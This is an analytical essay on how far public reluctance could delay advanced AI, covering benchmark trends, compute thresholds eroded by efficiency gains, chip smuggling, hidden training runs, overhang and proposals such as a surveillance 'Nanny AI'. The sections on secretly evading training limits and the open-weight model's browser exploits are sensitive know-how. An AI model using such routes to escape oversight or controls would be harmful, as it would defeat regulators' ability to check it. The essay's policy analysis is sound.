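AI should be easier to monitor than germs in a secret laboratory, because large data centres are as visible as power stations and inspectors would know where to look. However, AI Impacts points out that anyone can see a company building a nuclear plant, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. If developers learn to train dangerous models on fewer chips, AI will become more like biological weapons, where the difficulty of checking let the Soviet Union cheat for 20 years.

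**Visible harm.** People sometimes reject a technology before any disaster has happened. Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant four months before the Three Mile Island accident, and Europeans rejected GM food without any confirmed injuries. In 2022 Maas judged that the public was less averse to AI than to some technologies that governments had abandoned, but polls since then suggest that aversion to AI has grown. The break-ins of 2026 may strengthen it further. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 Fukushima accident, so a memorable AI accident could help opponents of AI for a long time.

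Such an accident could also turn people against the wrong target. AI Impacts argues that Chernobyl gave engineers good reason to design reactors more responsibly, but that much of the public concluded nuclear power should end. People frightened by an AI accident might likewise close the nearest data centre or ban a familiar chatbot while companies continue training more capable models elsewhere.

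## How much delay could reluctance buy, and how long could it last?

By any available measure, public concern has not yet slowed AI. But these measures are too coarse to detect a delay of a few weeks, and many of the constraints the public has won have not yet taken effect. American restraint alone could probably delay smarter-than-human AI by months. A delay of years would also require China to cooperate and officials to keep tightening limits on AI. The known proposals for permanently preventing smarter-than-human AI involve forms of control that many people who are reluctant to build it would also reject.

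### Is AI slowing down?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason step by step, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record. If scores had risen by 14 points a year from that of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, they would have reached only about 167 by then.

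Concern about AI rose most between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed high since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024. If concern had been slowing AI a lot, the pace should have fallen after 2023.

Release dates show a faint slowdown. In early 2026 each record-setting model came four to eight weeks after the last. After Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the next record took about 12 weeks and the one after that nearly ten. Companies were dealing with the aftermath of the summer's break-ins, which may explain the longer gaps. But the new models improved more on their predecessors, so the best score rose 11 or 12 points in those five months, about twice the usual pace.

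Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not delay OpenAI for long either. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

The computing capacity that companies install reflects their investment in AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Public concern probably did not cause this slowdown, although it had jumped just before. Few places had restricted data centres by then, and a sixfold increase is hard to repeat from a larger base.

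### Why a missing slowdown proves little

A real delay might not show up in these figures. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by six weeks. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points to the index. The 90 per cent range for a single score is four times as wide (159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5). The index also follows the best model from any company, so one company's release can hide another's pause. No model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

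Reluctance may have slowed AI while something else sped it up, which would make the delay hard to see. METR, the evaluation organisation, sent staff to work at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They estimated that scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). At that rate, the company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months. If it paused for six weeks of that year, it would still make about 20 months' worth. An outsider would see only the acceleration, even though the company had lost nearly three months of progress at the old pace.

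To measure the effect of reluctance, we would need to know how fast AI would have advanced without it. Chinese developers offer a very rough comparison. If reluctance had slowed only American companies, Chinese models should have caught up. In Epoch AI's table, the best Chinese model was 6.6 points behind the record at the start of December 2025 and 5.2 points behind in mid-July 2026, a change well within the margin of error. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how reluctant the Chinese public is, and Chinese developers learn from American models.

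It is also early to judge how much delay public reluctance could cause. Companies trained the models of 2026 in data centres that officials had approved before most of the local opposition began, and Congress has not passed a law to stop the companies.

### How a compute threshold wears out

Suppose a law forbids training a model with 10²⁵ operations or more, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and that number never changes. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, for example by choosing better data or changing a model's design. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁵/*r*ᵗ after *t* years.

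| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time on one chip, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²³ | 17 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² | 16 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 15 days |

The last column assumes a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption. Real training runs waste much of that capacity, so they might take two or three times as long.

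The three rates roughly span the published estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 95 per cent range runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold, based on the capabilities of recent frontier models and the compute used to train them.

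Even the lowest of these rates may be too high for anyone working far below the threshold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models. Those innovations, combined with others taken from the literature, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000-fold. Most of the difference seems to come from methods that help large models much more than small ones. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, which would leave the requirement above 10²⁴ after five years.

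A fixed compute threshold weakens as training becomes more efficient, even if everyone obeys it. If efficiency triples every year, then after five years a company using just under 10²⁵ operations could legally train a model as good as one that would take 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations today. By the usual estimates, that is more than a hundred times what GPT-4 took.

Officials could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and the Sanders–Casar bill would let them do so every year. If efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds annually to keep the permitted capability constant. After five years the law would cover a training run that 16 chips could finish in a month, so inspectors would have to watch universities and small firms as well as a handful of frontier developers. If efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, a single good gaming card (about 10¹⁴ operations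 a second) could by then finish a run at the threshold in five months, and enforcing the law would mean inspecting ordinary computers.

A better reply is that efficiency gains themselves depend on compute. Researchers have to test new methods on large models, because a method that works on a small one may fail at scale. A ban on frontier training would therefore slow the research that makes the ban less effective. Researchers at OpenAI do value compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 per cent of their team's compute and 40 per cent of its staff. If the agents are worth the same in both answers, the researchers value a tenth of the compute more than a tenth of the staff.

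A threshold of 10²⁵ operations leaves plenty of room for experiments. A company with 100,000 chips could run eight experiments of 10²⁴ operations every day without breaking the law. Only a limit on total compute, or on the number of chips, would slow this research much.

### When AI systems do the research

AI may also speed up efficiency research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff guessed AI caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. If AI doubled the speed of efficiency research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take 1.7 × 10²⁰, or two days on one chip. This is only an illustration, because METR measured test scores, not efficiency.

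The size of the acceleration is also in doubt. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but progress only doubled, so either they overestimated or other parts of the work held them up. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

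Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He is probably right. Such secrecy would make a threshold last longer, because outsiders would have to discover each improvement themselves. But officials would also have to guess how far to lower the threshold.

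Commentators disagree about how close full recursive self-improvement is. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that AI does much worse on real research than on tests, and that the length of task OpenAI's agents could finish with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts predicted. OpenAI's own figures offer some support for both views. Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, but they still failed more than half the time, and people remained central to the work.

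During a pause on training new models, companies could still use existing ones to develop better methods, then apply those methods as soon as the pause ended. This would gain them little in a year if Naam is right. But if thezvi is right, a pause would have to cover AI-run research as well as large training runs.

### Moving the work or hiding it

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the United States stopped and China's capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, China would take a little over two years to match what the United States has now. American export controls would probably lengthen that. But China could train one very capable model without matching the American total, because American companies divide their chips among several developers and millions of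 customers.

Developers could also secretly evade a limit. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 each, that is 100,000 chips, or fewer if the total included whole servers. The buyers were probably scattered, but 10,000 of these chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations within weeks, would need only about 15 megawatts. That is below the usual 25-megawatt cap in American towns, so the building would look like an ordinary data centre. Finding it would probably take records of chip sales or an informant.

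A secret developer could also start from the "open-weight" models that several companies publish, which anyone can download and modify. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best of these only six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. In an offline test, Epoch AI's researchers found that one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A pause could stop companies from publishing more of these models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

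### Does a pause store up a jump?

Muehlhauser and Salamon warned in 2012 of a "computing overhang", in which the software needed for general intelligence arrives late, when huge amounts of cheap computing power are already available. Opponents of a pause argue that one imposed by law could create the same problem. Chip factories would keep working while developers waited, so somebody could train a far larger model as soon as the pause ended.

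If computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year during a three-year pause, developers will have 15.6 times as much computing power at the end as at the beginning. Without the pause, they would have used the added power in yearly stages, and engineers and the public would have learned something from each new model. After the pause, developers might use it all at once. If efficiency research had also continued to produce threefold gains each year, the jump in effective compute would be another 27 times larger, or more than 400-fold in total.

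This is a good argument against ending a pause carelessly, but a weaker one against starting it. Even in the worst case, developers are no further ahead when the pause ends than they would have been without it. The harm comes from catching up suddenly, which regulators could prevent by raising the limit in stages. Companies would also probably buy fewer chips if they could not train new models, though they would still need some to serve customers. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would be 3.4 times as large after a three-year pause.

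In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped after a pause to where they would have been without it, and found no clear case. AI could be the first, because computing gets cheaper for reasons that have little to do with AI research.

The danger also depends on what people restrict. A ban on large training runs leaves existing chips in place and lets more accumulate. When a town refuses a data centre, no extra chips accumulate unless the developer builds elsewhere.

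### Months, years or for good

A delay of months requires the fewest people to agree. The leading American companies could stop together for perhaps three to six months without losing their lead over China. Nobody would need to inspect a foreign data centre or lower a threshold, because the pause would lose very little of its effect in that time.

A delay of several years would require China to stop too, and each government would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Officials would have to keep track of chips and tighten the limit every year, through at least one change of American president, even as each month without a disaster made the restriction seem less necessary. Other technologies have stayed on hold for decades, but mostly where people had a good substitute.

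A lasting refusal is harder still, because it has to succeed every year. A worldwide ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of lasting 50 years is only 8 per cent. The yearly risk would also rise as computing got cheaper, because more organisations could build the machine. If ten organisations could build it, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing so undetected, the ban would have about a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. With 1,000 such organisations, the chance would be 63 per cent.

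This is probably the best reason to share Chalmers's doubt that prevention could succeed indefinitely. He answered the objection that a single willing AI+ could defeat everyone else's reluctance by saying that earlier AI+ systems might control it. That is little help to people who want no AI+ at all, because without those earlier systems, human inspectors have to stop every willing builder themselves.

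Muehlhauser and Salamon mentioned two things that might give people enough power to delay or prevent AI. One is the "Nanny AI" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance systems, and control large numbers of robots. Its designers would give it the goals of reducing disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its mission. They would also make it strongly reluctant to increase its own intelligence quickly, and instruct it to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so it would only postpone superintelligence.

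The drawback is that people would have to build a smarter-than-human machine to avoid building an even smarter one. They would need to solve much of the control problem first, because a mistake in the goals of such a powerful system might be impossible to correct. Any country that built it alone would also be taking control of the world, which would give its rivals a strong reason to race or attack. The three in ten Americans who told pollsters that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI would presumably oppose this machine as well.

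The other possibility is a stable global totalitarian government. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes weakened largely because less committed successors replaced their founders, and because people could see that freer countries were doing better. Under a world government, people would have no freer country to compare theirs with, and new technology could help rulers identify dissidents or live much longer. Such a regime could license every chip and imprison anyone who trained a forbidden model.

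Caplan was warning of a catastrophe. Totalitarian governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and people living under this one could not flee to a neighbouring country. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a regime would arise within the next thousand years and then last a thousand or more. The regime might still build superintelligence. Its rulers would want capable AI for surveillance, and without voters or rivals to restrain them, they could reverse a decision not to build it at any time.
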